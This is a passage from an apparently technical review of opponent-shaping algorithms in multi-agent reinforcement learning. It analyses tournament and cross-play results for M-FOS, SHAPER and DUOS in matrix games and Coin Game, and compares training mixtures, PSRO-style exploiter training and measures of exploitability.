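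SHAPER placed first in the tournament, but its result against the naive learner is more revealing. SHAPER had trained on naive learners that use PPO, while the tournament's naive learner follows the exact gradient, so the two differ only in their algorithm. In Lee and colleagues' check before the tournament, which apparently used the PPO learner, SHAPER earned 0.72 in one seat and 0.76 in the other. It earned 0.13 against the exact-gradient learner.

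A higher score was possible against the exact-gradient learner, since M-FOS scored 0.47 and M-FOS-H, which like SHAPER cannot see its co-player's policy, scored 0.40. So a large part of SHAPER's drop in score seems to come from transfer. The change of algorithm may not be the only cause, because the exact-gradient learner computes its update from an approximate table of SHAPER's policy, whereas a PPO learner uses the moves SHAPER actually makes.

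In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change instead raised SHAPER's score, from 2.97 in the check to 3.53 in the tournament. An unfamiliar algorithm can evidently be easier to shape than the familiar one, so a high score against a new learner does not prove adaptation.

### Coin Game

SHAPER won Coin Game as well, with 0.334 points per step. M-FOS averaged 0.194, DUOS 0.048, the naive learner −0.289 and Reciprocator −0.559.

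DUOS's place in the middle is little evidence about shaping, because its rule for this game had ended up as plain policy-gradient learning, which made it in effect a second naive learner. It still beat the official naive learner, which uses PPO, by 0.230 to −0.216, but this pairing mostly compares two ways of learning to collect coins.

M-FOS and SHAPER had an even larger advantage of this sort, because they had already learned to move around the grid, while DUOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner started each lifetime with untrained playing networks. The combined scores suggest that no player was steering another towards cooperation. A coin adds 1 to the pair's total if its owner takes it and subtracts 1 if the other player does, so two cooperative players would have a clearly positive total. M-FOS and SHAPER together averaged −0.27 per step, and SHAPER and the naive learner averaged −0.22,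 so in both pairings the players took each other's coins more often than their own.

### Would a naive learner have done as well?

One of the controls described earlier puts a naive learner in the shaper's place. The tournament allows this comparison because the naive learner also played every other entrant. For each shaper, the table below gives its average score against the opponents that both it and the naive learner faced, then the naive learner's average against the same opponents. These averages are calculated from Lee and colleagues' head-to-head results. They exclude the shaper's games against the naive learner, which was the most familiar opponent for M-FOS and SHAPER.

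| Game | M-FOS / naive | SHAPER / naive | DUOS / naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.63 / 1.72 | 1.72 / 1.65 | 1.93 / 1.74 |
| Matching pennies | −0.08 / −0.14 | 0.12 / −0.21 | 0.05 / −0.20 |
| Chicken | 0.82 / 1.64 | 0.83 / 1.64 | 1.12 / 1.48 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.62 / 3.22 | 3.53 / 3.23 | 3.43 / 3.51 |
| Coin Game | 0.12 / −0.24 | 0.27 / −0.13 | −0.01 / −0.31 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, all of M-FOS's advantage over naive learning came from its games against naive learners. Against the other co-players, it did slightly worse than a naive learner would have, and SHAPER did only slightly better. With so few training runs, these small differences could easily be noise. In Chicken, meta-training halved the reward of both shapers.

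The naive learner should have been easy to beat, because most other entrants either were trained to exploit naive learners or assume they are facing one. This makes the shapers' results in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken look worse. It also means some of their advantage in matching pennies reflects how badly the naive learner was exploited, not how well the shapers played.

M-FOS and SHAPER did clearly better than the naive learner in Stag Hunt and Coin Game. But a habit of hunting stag could explain the first result, and starting out better at collecting coins could explain the second. SHAPER's score of 0.12 in matching pennies is harder to explain this way, because no fixed habit is profitable in that game against an opponent that adapts, so SHAPER must have been responding to what its opponents did. The memory experiments showed, though, that tracking a co-player's current policy may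 be enough for that, without a model of how the co-player learns.

Of DUOS, M-FOS and SHAPER, only DUOS had a noticeable advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, where it earned 0.19 more than the naive learner. It had also trained on a much more varied set of co-players. But DUOS is a different kind of agent from the other two, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of its advantage came from its training partners and how much from its design.

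### Problems with the tournament

Some of the entrants may be weaker or stronger than the methods they stand for. Lee and colleagues checked each one against its original paper where they could, and wrote down almost all of the pass marks before running the checks. M-FOS passed in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. Several others were less straightforward:

- SHAPER narrowly missed its pass mark in the prisoner's dilemma, and entered anyway with a warning attached.
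- M-FOS was considerably stronger in Coin Game than its paper reports. With the original code it earned 70.9 over a lifetime, compared with the published 44.3.
- Reciprocator failed in all eight runs when built from the formula in its paper and passed in all eight with the released code, which Lee and colleagues therefore used. Its effect in Coin Game takes about 25 episodes to appear, and the tournament's lifetimes lasted only 16.
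- The rebuilt COALA-PG, as mentioned earlier, never learned to tell naive learners from other shapers, so its poor results against other shapers don't count for much against the original method.

The field of opponents does not include LOQA or Advantage Alignment, which shape their co-players through estimates of how much those co-players value each action. Lee and colleagues reproduced LOQA's published result in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none with the settings in its code. They could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's result in any of six runs. Leaving the two out was reasonable, but it means that few of the opponents are both strong and built on a different principle from LOLA or M-FOS.

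The shapers are hard to compare with one another because they had unequal information, as described earlier. This affects the finding that M-FOS loses most of its advantage against new opponents less, because M-FOS had the same kind of access in every pairing, except that its tables for recurrent co-players were approximate. The approximation does not explain M-FOS's poor results against LOLA and POLA, which are not recurrent.

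The overall ranking is the least reliable result because it depends on which algorithms are included. Lee and colleagues first scored Chicken without SHAPER, and DUOS came first with 1.81, ahead of LOLA, Reciprocator and the naive learner. Then they added SHAPER, which goes straight. Opponents that gave way scored almost 1 point per round against it, and those that didn't scored almost nothing. The original algorithms still played each other the same way, but DUOS fell to third with 1.52, and the naive learner rose from fourth to second even though its average dropped from 1.64 to 1.53.

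Rescaling makes this worse. With SHAPER in the field, the best and worst scores were only 0.22 points apart in Chicken, compared with 0.91 in Stag Hunt. Each game's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.1 points counts about four times as much in Chicken as in Stag Hunt. The naive learner's rescaled score for Chicken rose from 0.20 to 0.87 when SHAPER joined. The published intervals around the overall scores cover variation between training runs, but not this dependence on which algorithms are in the field.

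### SHAPER's cross-play in a gridworld

Khan and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind two years earlier. They trained shapers on naive learners in the grid game where players collect tokens and then meet to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each row of the table gives one shaper's reward per episode against the shaper in each column, averaged over five runs.

| | Against SHAPER | Against Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
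|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

For comparison, two naive learners that start together earn 5.56 each in this game, and SHAPER earns 22.44 against a naive learner.

SHAPER and M-FOS each did well in self-play, although neither had trained on it. Against each other, their scores fell to 7.32 and 5.08, about the level of two naive learners. This gridworld result matches the tournament result for the same pair, even though Khan and colleagues used a different game, different networks and an independent training run. The self-play results differ, because M-FOS did very badly against itself in the tournament's prisoner's dilemma. The original M-FOS reads policy tables in matrix games and cannot do so in a gridworld, so the two versions may have learned quite different strategies.

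The Good Shepherd scored exactly 0 against itself in every run. Players in this game receive rewards only when they meet, so the most likely explanation is that the two Good Shepherds never met. Each may have been waiting for the other to approach, as a naive learner would have learned to do. If so, they failed to coordinate in a way that tests against naive learners could not have revealed.

SHAPER scored 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, its highest score in these experiments, and the Good Shepherd also earned more than the 16.16 it gets against a naive learner. Khan and colleagues take the cross-play results as a sign that SHAPER's design produces policies that are more robust outside its training distribution. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on one very good pairing and one mediocre one, and the co-player in the good pairing never changes its policy.

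All the networks in this experiment were frozen, so no agent learned in the usual sense, although SHAPER and M-FOS could still adapt through memory. The results therefore show how trained shapers perform against each other, but give little evidence about whether a shaper can influence what an unfamiliar algorithm learns.

### People as co-players

Of the co-players tested so far, humans have the learning rule least like a gradient step. Balaguer and colleagues trained a version of the Good Shepherd entirely on simulated gradient learners, then had it manage an investment game for groups of four people.

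Each of four people receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the shaper divides it among them. The shaper's objective is to maximise the group's average income, which rises as people contribute more. The simulated learners took ten gradient steps per lifetime, and the human groups played ten rounds under each way of dividing the pool. Data came from 236 groups.

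The trained shaper produced higher incomes than four standard ways of dividing the pool, both with simulated learners and with people. Balaguer and colleagues cautiously call this a basic transfer. This experiment is the only one here in which a shaper trained purely on gradient learners was tested on co-players whose learning rule nobody could write down.

It is also a favourable case for the shaper. If the pool is divided equally, a person who contributes 1 gets back 1.6/4 = 0.4 and loses 0.6. If it is divided in proportion to contributions, the same person gets back 1.6 and gains 0.6. Anyone who responds to money will contribute more under the second arrangement, whether they follow gradients, imitate others or work out the best response. Because the shaper controls its co-players' incentives so directly, how they learn matters little. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can reward and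 punish only through its own moves, and its co-player may be doing the same to it.

The shaper and the people also had largely compatible objectives, unlike M-FOS and SHAPER in Chicken. The data have a serious gap, because the experimenters substituted random choices when someone dropped out and later removed these from the analysis, which took out 39% of all responses. The remaining participants had still played alongside the random choices, so they may have behaved differently than they would have in a complete group.

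## Choosing the mix of co-players to train against

M-FOS and SHAPER crashed into each other in Chicken because both had trained only against naive learners, which soon give way. The obvious remedy is to train against other kinds of co-player as well, but the result depends on the proportion of each kind.

Take the prisoner's dilemma on the tournament's payoff scale, and suppose a shaper can either exploit its co-player or reciprocate. Going by Lee and colleagues' results for M-FOS and SHAPER, exploiting earns about 3.9 per round from a naive learner but only about 1.4 from another exploiter. Reciprocating earns about 3 from a naive learner or another reciprocator. If a share $w$ of the co-players are naive learners and the rest are copies of the shaper, its average reward is

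- $3.9w + 1.4(1-w)$ if it always exploits,
- $3$ if it always reciprocates,
- $3.9w + 3(1-w)$ if it works out whom it is facing and acts accordingly.

Always exploiting earns more than always reciprocating when $w$ is above 0.64. Telling the two kinds of co-player apart adds the most reward at $w = 0.64$, nearly 0.6 per round, and adds nothing when $w$ is 0 or 1. These figures ignore any reward lost while identifying the co-player, and training may not reach the best of the three strategies.

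The table shows the share of training play in each published mixture.

| Training mixture | Copies or other agents in training | Naive learners | Fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS schedule | 0%, rising to 100% | 100%, falling to 0% | 0% |
| COALA-PG mixed pool | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| DUOS, first stage | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| DUOS, self-play only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Weis and colleagues | 50% | 0% | 50% |

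### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues studied the effect of the mix in a prisoner's dilemma where they could calculate every payoff exactly. Agents that trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started out always defecting. Their policies closely resembled the "zero-determinant" strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, which can fix a player's gains at a multiple of its co-player's.

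Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, and an extorter aims to get twice what its co-player gets. It can do this by cooperating 80% of the time after the co-player has cooperated and never after the co-player has defected. A co-player that always cooperates then gets 0.6 per round and the extorter gets 1.2. The co-player follows the gradient of its own payoff, regardless of how much the extorter gets. Since that payoff is 0.6 times its own rate of cooperation, full cooperation is its best reply.

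Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and the agents became cooperative. When two such extorters meet, they soon defect against each other and earn nothing. But each now faces a co-player against which cooperating earns more, so ordinary learning pushes both towards cooperation.

Agents that trained only on each other from the start stayed at mutual defection. Neither could watch the other learn, so neither found out that rewarding cooperation would produce more of it. With naive learners in the pool, permanent mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that always defects can earn more from naive learners by sometimes cooperating after they cooperate. Even agents that began with about a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation escaped defection this way and eventually cooperated with each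 other.

The balance between the two pressures also matters. LOLA agents that simulate many naive learning steps try to extort each other. Meulemans and colleagues improved their results by mixing in the ordinary gradient, which treats the co-player as it currently is. They gave this gradient no weight for agents that simulated one or two steps, 25% for three steps, 40% for ten and 60% for twenty.

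Even when training only against copies produces cooperation, that cooperation may depend on a convention that other agents don't share. For example, two copies could learn to defect exactly twice at the start and then cooperate only with a co-player that did the same. They would score well together but badly with a cooperative agent that hadn't learned this opening. Pairing agents from separate training runs is a simple way to check for this.

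### M-FOS: from naive learners to self-play

Lu and colleagues train M-FOS agents against naive learners at first, then gradually replace these with other M-FOS agents. The probability of meeting a naive learner, $\lambda$, starts at 1 and falls to 0. They avoid plain self-play because its outcome is unstable and depends heavily on how the agents start out. The idea comes from the tracing procedure, a game-theoretic method for choosing among equilibria, in which players begin with a shared guess about each other's behaviour and then repeatedly adapt to each other.

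The paper gives no rate for the decline, but Lee and colleagues found one in the released code. In the prisoner's dilemma, $\lambda$ falls by 0.0015 per update and reaches zero after 667 of the 1,024 updates. About two-thirds of updates are therefore self-play. In Coin Game, $\lambda$ reaches zero after 200 of 1,000 updates, so about 90% of updates are self-play.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents averaged −1.01, almost the −1 that mutual cooperation gives, with policies close to tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues' own runs also ended in near-perfect cooperation. The last 350 or so updates included no naive learners, so naive learners may be necessary to start cooperation but not to sustain it, at least for that long.

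Coin Game results were less reliable. Lu and colleagues report 20.56 points per lifetime for each M-FOS agent in self-play, compared with 4.25 for pairs of PPO learners. Lee and colleagues ran the original code three times and got 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42. Only the last run met their pass mark of 15.4. In their own version of the game, two runs scored above 25 and the third scored −3.48.

These scores all come from pairs of agents that learned together. Neither paper reports how such an agent plays against an agent from another run, or whether it can still shape a naive learner after hundreds of updates without meeting one. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, forgetting how to shape naive learners doesn't lower the agent's training reward.

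### COALA-PG: a permanent mixture

Meulemans and colleagues kept naive learners in the pool throughout. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments with recurrent networks, a COALA-PG agent met a naive learner with probability 0.75 and another shaper otherwise. Four shapers trained at once, and each could meet the other three. The naive learners came from ten sets of starting weights, and all used the same algorithm and learning rate.

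Without knowing whom they faced, the shapers extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, the shapers no longer cooperated. But the mixture was not enough on its own, since the same networks defected when they trained in it with M-FOS's gradient.

In a variation, COALA-PG agents and agents trained with M-FOS's gradient each trained only against naive learners and the other kind of agent. The COALA-PG agents received an average reward of 0.850 and the others 0.853, where full cooperation gives a reward of 1. M-FOS's gradient therefore led to cooperation with COALA-PG agents but defection with another kind of shaper. Because the pairs had trained together, this result doesn't show how they would perform with unfamiliar partners.

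The mixture also worked in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if players clean a river. Players can "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five steps. The naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so Meulemans and colleagues started them from the shapers' current weights. After training in this pool, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with the other methods.

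Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the mixed-pool result in the prisoner's dilemma. Their reconstruction scored 0.035 on a measure of recovery, below the pass mark of 0.5 they had set. It failed again when they restored the original number of optimisation steps. The reconstruction had passed the check on naive learners alone, so the part that failed was the shift from exploitation to cooperation.

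The reconstruction may have missed something, since there is no released code to compare it with. The original result could also depend on finely tuned settings. Meulemans and colleagues chose their settings with a search and then tested them on five fresh runs. A lucky run is therefore an unlikely explanation, but those tests give little evidence of how well the method works with slightly different settings.

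### DUOS: copies, naive learners and fixed strategies

DUOS's first training mixture adds co-players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Neither kind learns, so the agent cannot shape them, and its best reply to both in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. An agent that meets them alongside naive learners and copies of itself has to find out whether cooperating will change how its co-player acts.

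DUOS also has a different incentive in self-play from M-FOS or COALA-PG, because Lee and colleagues train each copy on the average of the two players' payoffs instead of its own. Switching from defection to cooperation then raises this average by 0.5 if the other copy cooperates and by 1.5 if it defects. The game is no longer a dilemma, so copies can learn to cooperate without first learning to extort. In matching pennies the average is always 0, so the 40% of training devoted to self-play has no effect on what DUOS learns.

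The mixture taught DUOS to treat different co-players differently. By the end of a lifetime in the prisoner's dilemma, it exploited naive learners but cooperated with copies of itself in 99.8% of rounds. DUOS agents from different training runs cooperated with each other in much the same way, so their cooperation did not depend on a convention specific to one run.

DUOS did worse against unfamiliar shapers. It averaged 2.93 against other DUOS agents, but less than 2 against M-FOS or SHAPER. In Chicken, its rule from the prisoner's dilemma earned 2.92 in self-play and close to nothing against M-FOS or SHAPER. Training against copies of itself seems to have prepared it for other versions of DUOS more than for shapers in general.

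Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS only on self-play, again with averaged payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it trained for 256,000 lifetimes, about a tenth as many as the M-FOS schedule uses for self-play. Two copies starting from random policies reached full cooperation by about the tenth episode, and separately trained versions also learned to cooperate in Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Coin Game, the self-play version earned 0.075 per step, about the same as the M-FOS schedule's 0.073, but it used about 270 times as many self-play lifetimes.

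This may seem to conflict with Meulemans and colleagues' finding that shapers need naive learners to escape defection. The averaged payoffs most likely explain the difference, because Meulemans and colleagues' agents each maximised their own reward. Lee and colleagues did not enter the self-play version in the tournament as a control for the DUOS mixture, so it is unclear how much the naive learners and fixed strategies contributed to DUOS's results against strangers.

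### Random strategies instead of naive learners

Weis and colleagues found that training against a mixed pool of co-players can produce cooperation without any hand-built naive learners. Their agents are recurrent networks that play the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds and remember everything in the current episode. An agent plays half its episodes against another agent in training and the other half against a fixed strategy, whose usual five probabilities of cooperating are each chosen at random between 0 and 1. The agent has to work out from the moves alone what kind of opponent it faces.

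By the earlier arithmetic, cooperating is the agent's better choice only if the co-player's chance of cooperating is more than about 0.5 higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. If those two probabilities are random, this happens one time in eight. That is only a rough guide, because the co-players' actual strategies also respond to their own last move. Defection is usually the better choice, but an agent has to try cooperating to discover the exceptions.

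Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms. One was A2C, a standard method that reinforces actions that turn out better than expected. The other was their own Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which repeats the following cycle 30 times:

1. Train a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in all games recorded so far. The first batch is 200,000 games between random strategies.
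2. Before each move, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value $Q$ of each action.
3. Multiply the network's own probability for each action by $e^{0.01Q}$ and rescale. An action worth 10 points more than the alternative therefore has its odds raised by about 10%.
4. Play 20,000 games this way and add them to the record.

With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, or kept them but told each agent its opponent's identity at the start. To identify the opponent, each agent received the logarithms of the strategy's five probabilities, or a row of zeros if the opponent was another learning agent.

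The identity test is especially informative because it left the mixture unchanged. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can keep a separate policy for learners and need not apply what it learned from the random strategies. The effect on cooperation is then the same as if the two learners trained only against each other. The removal test is slightly harder to interpret for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also replaced its initial games with games of random moves. This problem doesn't affect A2C, which starts without recorded games and still collapsed.

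### From diversity to cooperation, link by link

Weis and colleagues explain the result as a chain of four steps and tested each one:

1. **Varied opponents teach an agent to adapt.** They trained a PPI agent on random strategies alone, then played it against several specific strategies. It found the best reply to each within the episode.
2. **An adaptive agent is open to extortion.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent took the larger share of the reward by steering how the frozen one adapted.
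3. **Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** They trained two of the extorting agents against each other. Both became more cooperative, within episodes as well as over the course of training.
4. **A mixed pool combines these pressures.** Partway through training in the full mixture, agents tried to extort each other early in an episode and cooperated more later on. They mostly defected against random strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

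The agents themselves act as the naive learners, so this training includes no separate ones. Each agent adapts quickly within an episode, as a naive learner does over a lifetime, while training changes its weights slowly enough for the other to learn how it adapts.

The evidence is stronger for PPI than for A2C. In the second step, the new A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round, so the frozen agent earned at most 0.5. But the new agent's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated weakness in the frozen agent's particular network. In the third step, pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they returned to defection.

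The first three experiments show that each step can happen, but not that it does happen in the full mixture. A simpler explanation is that agents learn to cooperate with anyone who reciprocates by playing against random strategies, and then do the same with each other. Removing the random strategies or revealing identities would prevent cooperation under this explanation too. The extortion that Weis and colleagues saw partway through training favours their account, but they did not test the two explanations against each other.

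Their results also lend some support to the COALA-PG finding that Lee and colleagues could not reproduce, since in both cases cooperation appears only in a mixed pool. But three of the seven authors also worked on COALA-PG, so the support is not independent, and the co-players are different.

An agent that adapts to its co-player gives that co-player a way to steer it, and this route to cooperation depends on that weakness. Weis and colleagues demonstrated the weakness in the agent that had trained only against random strategies. They did not train a new opponent against the finished agents from the mixed pool, so it is unknown whether those agents had learned to resist extortion or only to cooperate with partners that didn't attempt it.

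### Varied policies and varied learning rules

A training pool can contain many policies but only one learning rule. The naive learners in the COALA-PG pool have ten starting points but all learn in the same way. The random strategies of Weis and colleagues do not learn at all.

An earlier shaper called Meta-MAPG has the same limitation, because its training co-players start with different policies but all learn in the same way. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains it in rock-paper-scissors against "personas", each of which starts out favouring one move with a probability between 1/3 and 1. Meta-MAPG could not properly exploit its co-player's learning without the part of its update that accounts for that learning.

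The difference matters because a shaper that can track its co-player's current policy may still be unable to predict the next one, as in the matching-pennies example.

Research on purely cooperative games gives some reason to expect a varied mix to help. In the cooking game Overcooked, *PopGen* (2026) reports that agents did better with new partners when they had trained with a larger and more varied population. Adding a fourth training partner raised performance by 34%. However, those partners varied in behaviour but shared the agent's goal, so a new partner had no reason to exploit the agent.

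DUOS's later training stages come closest to varying the learning rules. Their naive learners learn at different speeds, and their fixed strategies include tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, and a strategy that repeats whatever action last gave a high reward. Another co-player follows a nearly fixed random strategy for one to ten episodes before it starts to learn. Exploiters make up 30% of the mixture.

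Lee and colleagues entered versions of DUOS with and without these stages in the same tournaments. Most of the opponents, including LOLA, Reciprocator and SHAPER, used rules that neither version had trained on. The table shows the change in DUOS's average reward in the three games with a cooperative element.

| Game | Change in mean reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +0.020 | −0.151 to +0.191 |
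| Chicken | −0.011 | −0.055 to +0.034 |
| Stag Hunt | +0.178 | −0.037 to +0.392 |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero. Only matching pennies showed a clear gain over full-length lifetimes, and the exploiters are the most likely reason. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning rules because the later stages also added exploiters and fixed strategies and raised training steps from 800 to 2,000.

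No study covered here varies only the number or kind of learning rules in training and then tests the shaper on a rule absent from training. Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. changed the training mix but measured cooperation between agents that had trained together. Garcia Segura et al. varied the learner's starting policy but trained a separate shaper for each one.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple in a matrix game. One could take five learning rules, such as the exact gradient, PPO, an immediate best response, LOLA and Reciprocator, and train a separate shaper of the same kind on each set of one, two or four of them. Each shaper would train for the same total number of lifetimes and then face the rules left out of its training. Another group of shapers, trained on one rule with a much wider range of starting policies, would show whether varying the policies works as well as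 varying the rules. There are 20 sets, so at the 4.2 million lifetimes that Lee and colleagues used for M-FOS, one run of each would take about 84 million lifetimes, plus those for the extra group.

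## Training against co-players built to exploit the shaper

A hand-picked mixture of co-players covers only the weaknesses its designers thought of. The alternative is to search for a co-player that exploits the current shaper, add it to the training distribution, retrain the shaper, and repeat.

### Policy-Space Response Oracles

The best-known form of this search is Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It works as follows:

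1. Give each player a single policy that acts at random.
2. Play every policy against every other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each of its policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy to earn as much as possible against the other player's mixture, which stays fixed.
5. Add the new policies to the table, fill in the missing payoffs, and go back to step 3.

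In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. Paper beats rock, so both add paper. With only those two moves, the equilibrium is to play paper, so both add scissors. With all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response earns more than 0 against that. Players who trained only against the latest addition would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever.

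This version, which uses a Nash equilibrium as the mixture, is the double oracle algorithm. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, traces it to a 2003 paper on robust planning.

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) notes that PSRO's mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Other games are harder because they can have several very different equilibria, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that the new policies may overfit to one of them. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 16 ways of choosing the mixture across 12 games. In Sheriff, a game that is neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative, several of the methods approached equilibrium only erratically, and the choice of method significantly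 affected the players' combined payoff.

### How DUOS uses the idea

Lee and colleagues adapted PSRO for the later stages of DUOS's training. They ran six rounds, each with these steps:

1. Freeze the current update rule.
2. Train a new exploiter from scratch to maximise its own reward over a lifetime against that rule.
3. Play the current and earlier versions of the rule against every exploiter found so far, and record DUOS's reward in a table.
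4. Use the table to decide how often each exploiter should appear in training.
5. Retrain the rule for 200 steps with 30% self-play, 25% naive learners, 30% exploiters and 15% fixed strategies.

The exploiter is a small network with 1,605 parameters. Before each episode, it takes as input DUOS's policy for that episode, its own previous policy and the share of the lifetime that has passed, and it outputs its next policy. This makes it a learning rule, not just a strategy. It closely resembles an M-FOS trained against DUOS, but has the advantage of receiving DUOS's next policy before it outputs its own.

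Step 4 is a linear program. Let $U_{ij}$ be the reward that version $i$ of DUOS earns against exploiter $j$, and let $q_j$ be the probability of drawing that exploiter. The program finds the probabilities that minimise

$$\max_i \sum_j q_j U_{ij},$$

which is the reward of whichever version does best against the mixture. Suppose an early version earns −0.4 against exploiter A and −0.1 against exploiter B, while a later version earns 0 and −0.3. With A alone, the later version would lose nothing. With B alone, the early version would lose only 0.1. Drawing A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time makes both versions lose 0.2. Old exploiters can therefore stay in training, which makes it less likely that DUOS will forget how to resist them.

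Lee and colleagues deploy the last version of the rule instead of a mixture of versions. PSRO's convergence result is about mixtures, so it would not apply to DUOS even if the search ran for much longer than six rounds.

### Matching pennies: a clear improvement

To measure exploitability, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter for twice as long as the exploiters used in training. From its reward, they subtracted what a reference strategy earns against the same version of DUOS. In matching pennies, the reference strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which always earns 0 on average, so exploitability equals the exploiter's reward.

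The table compares DUOS before and after the six rounds.

| Measure | Before | After | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 | −0.292 to −0.171 |
| Margin against M-FOS | −0.020 | +0.124 | +0.144 | +0.057 to +0.231 |
| Margin against M-FOS-H | −0.199 | +0.026 | +0.225 | +0.145 to +0.305 |
| Margin against SHAPER | −0.092 | +0.019 | +0.111 | +0.065 to +0.158 |
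| Mean reward in the tournament | 0.029 | 0.073 | +0.043 | +0.022 to +0.065 |

Before these rounds of training, DUOS was about as exploitable as a player that never learns. By a rough calculation, a policy drawn from DUOS's random starting distribution and never updated would lose at least 0.35 per game round to a co-player that could see the policy. After the training, DUOS lost 0.144 per game round, the same as a player that always picks one side of the coin with 57% probability.

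DUOS could reduce its exploitability almost to zero by moving to equal probabilities and staying there, but then it would earn nothing from naive learners. To exploit a naive learner, it has to favour one side at least some of the time, and a co-player that can see this will profit from it.

M-FOS and SHAPER were not in the training mixture, so the better margins against them are evidence of transfer. The result against SHAPER is more impressive because SHAPER chooses its moves round by round from memory, whereas M-FOS reads and outputs policy tables much as the exploiters do.

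Nearly all of DUOS's gain in the tournament came from matches against the three trained shapers. In a zero-sum game, a margin is twice the winner's reward, so the three improvements in the table add up to 0.24 points of reward, out of a total gain of about 0.26 across all six opponents. On balance, DUOS became harder for shapers to exploit without earning less against the naive learner, LOLA and POLA.

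Exploiters are the most likely cause, because only they consistently punish DUOS for being predictable. Self-play has no effect on what DUOS learns in this game, naive learners are easy to exploit, and fixed strategies cannot adapt to DUOS's mistakes. But the six rounds also added 1,200 training steps, new fixed strategies and a wider range of step sizes. A proper control would train DUOS for the same 1,200 steps on the same mixture without exploiters.

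The 0.144 is also a lower bound because, as Bighashdel and colleagues point out, an approximate best response can underestimate how much a player could gain. The fresh exploiter also had the same inputs and network design as the exploiters used in training. An exploiter with memory of the whole lifetime might find weaknesses that these exploiters could not.

### The prisoner's dilemma: no detectable change

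In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.114 to +0.057. Exploitability fell in only three of the five training runs. The tournament score did not change detectably either.

There was little room for improvement. An exploitability of 0.106 means that an exploiter earned only about 0.1 points more per round than tit-for-tat, the reference strategy in this game.

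Low exploitability is not necessarily a sign of good play, though. Against a player that always defects, the best response is also to defect, which earns 1 per round. Tit-for-tat earns 0.96 because it cooperates in the opening round. A permanent defector therefore has an exploitability of just 0.04, lower than DUOS's, even though it never cooperates with anyone. (For a player that always cooperates, the figure is 2.)

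Each exploiter trains to maximise its own reward, but the linear program weights exploiters by how little DUOS earns against them. These objectives are equivalent in matching pennies, because the exploiter gains whatever DUOS loses. In the prisoner's dilemma they can differ, since an exploiter can hurt DUOS badly while earning very little itself.

Suppose one exploiter has learned to extort DUOS, earning 3 per round and leaving DUOS with 2. Another has trained badly and is stuck in mutual defection with DUOS, with both earning 1. If all versions of DUOS get these results, the linear program gives all the weight to the second exploiter. DUOS then practises only against the failed exploiter, from which it can learn only to defect, and it already learns that from the permanent defectors in its training. It is unclear whether this happened in practice. In Coin Game, Lee and colleagues scored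 exploiters by DUOS's margin instead, which would favour the extorter in this example.

### Opponents that only do damage

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues studied an extreme form of this problem, in which adversaries train only to minimise another player's reward. In a cooperative game, such an adversary can simply refuse to cooperate, which they call self-sabotage.

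In Lauffer and colleagues' example, the victim chooses between A and B. The adversary has an action D, which works well if the victim chooses B, and an action E, which gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. An unrestricted adversary always chooses E, and the victim learns nothing because A and B are equally bad against it. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the victim could play. This rules out E but allows D, and the victim learns from D not to rely on A.

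The method enforces the requirement through opponent shaping during training. The adversary is trained only to maximise its own reward with a partner called a manipulator, not to hurt the victim. The manipulator shapes the adversary's learning so that the resulting policy does badly with the victim, and is discarded after training.

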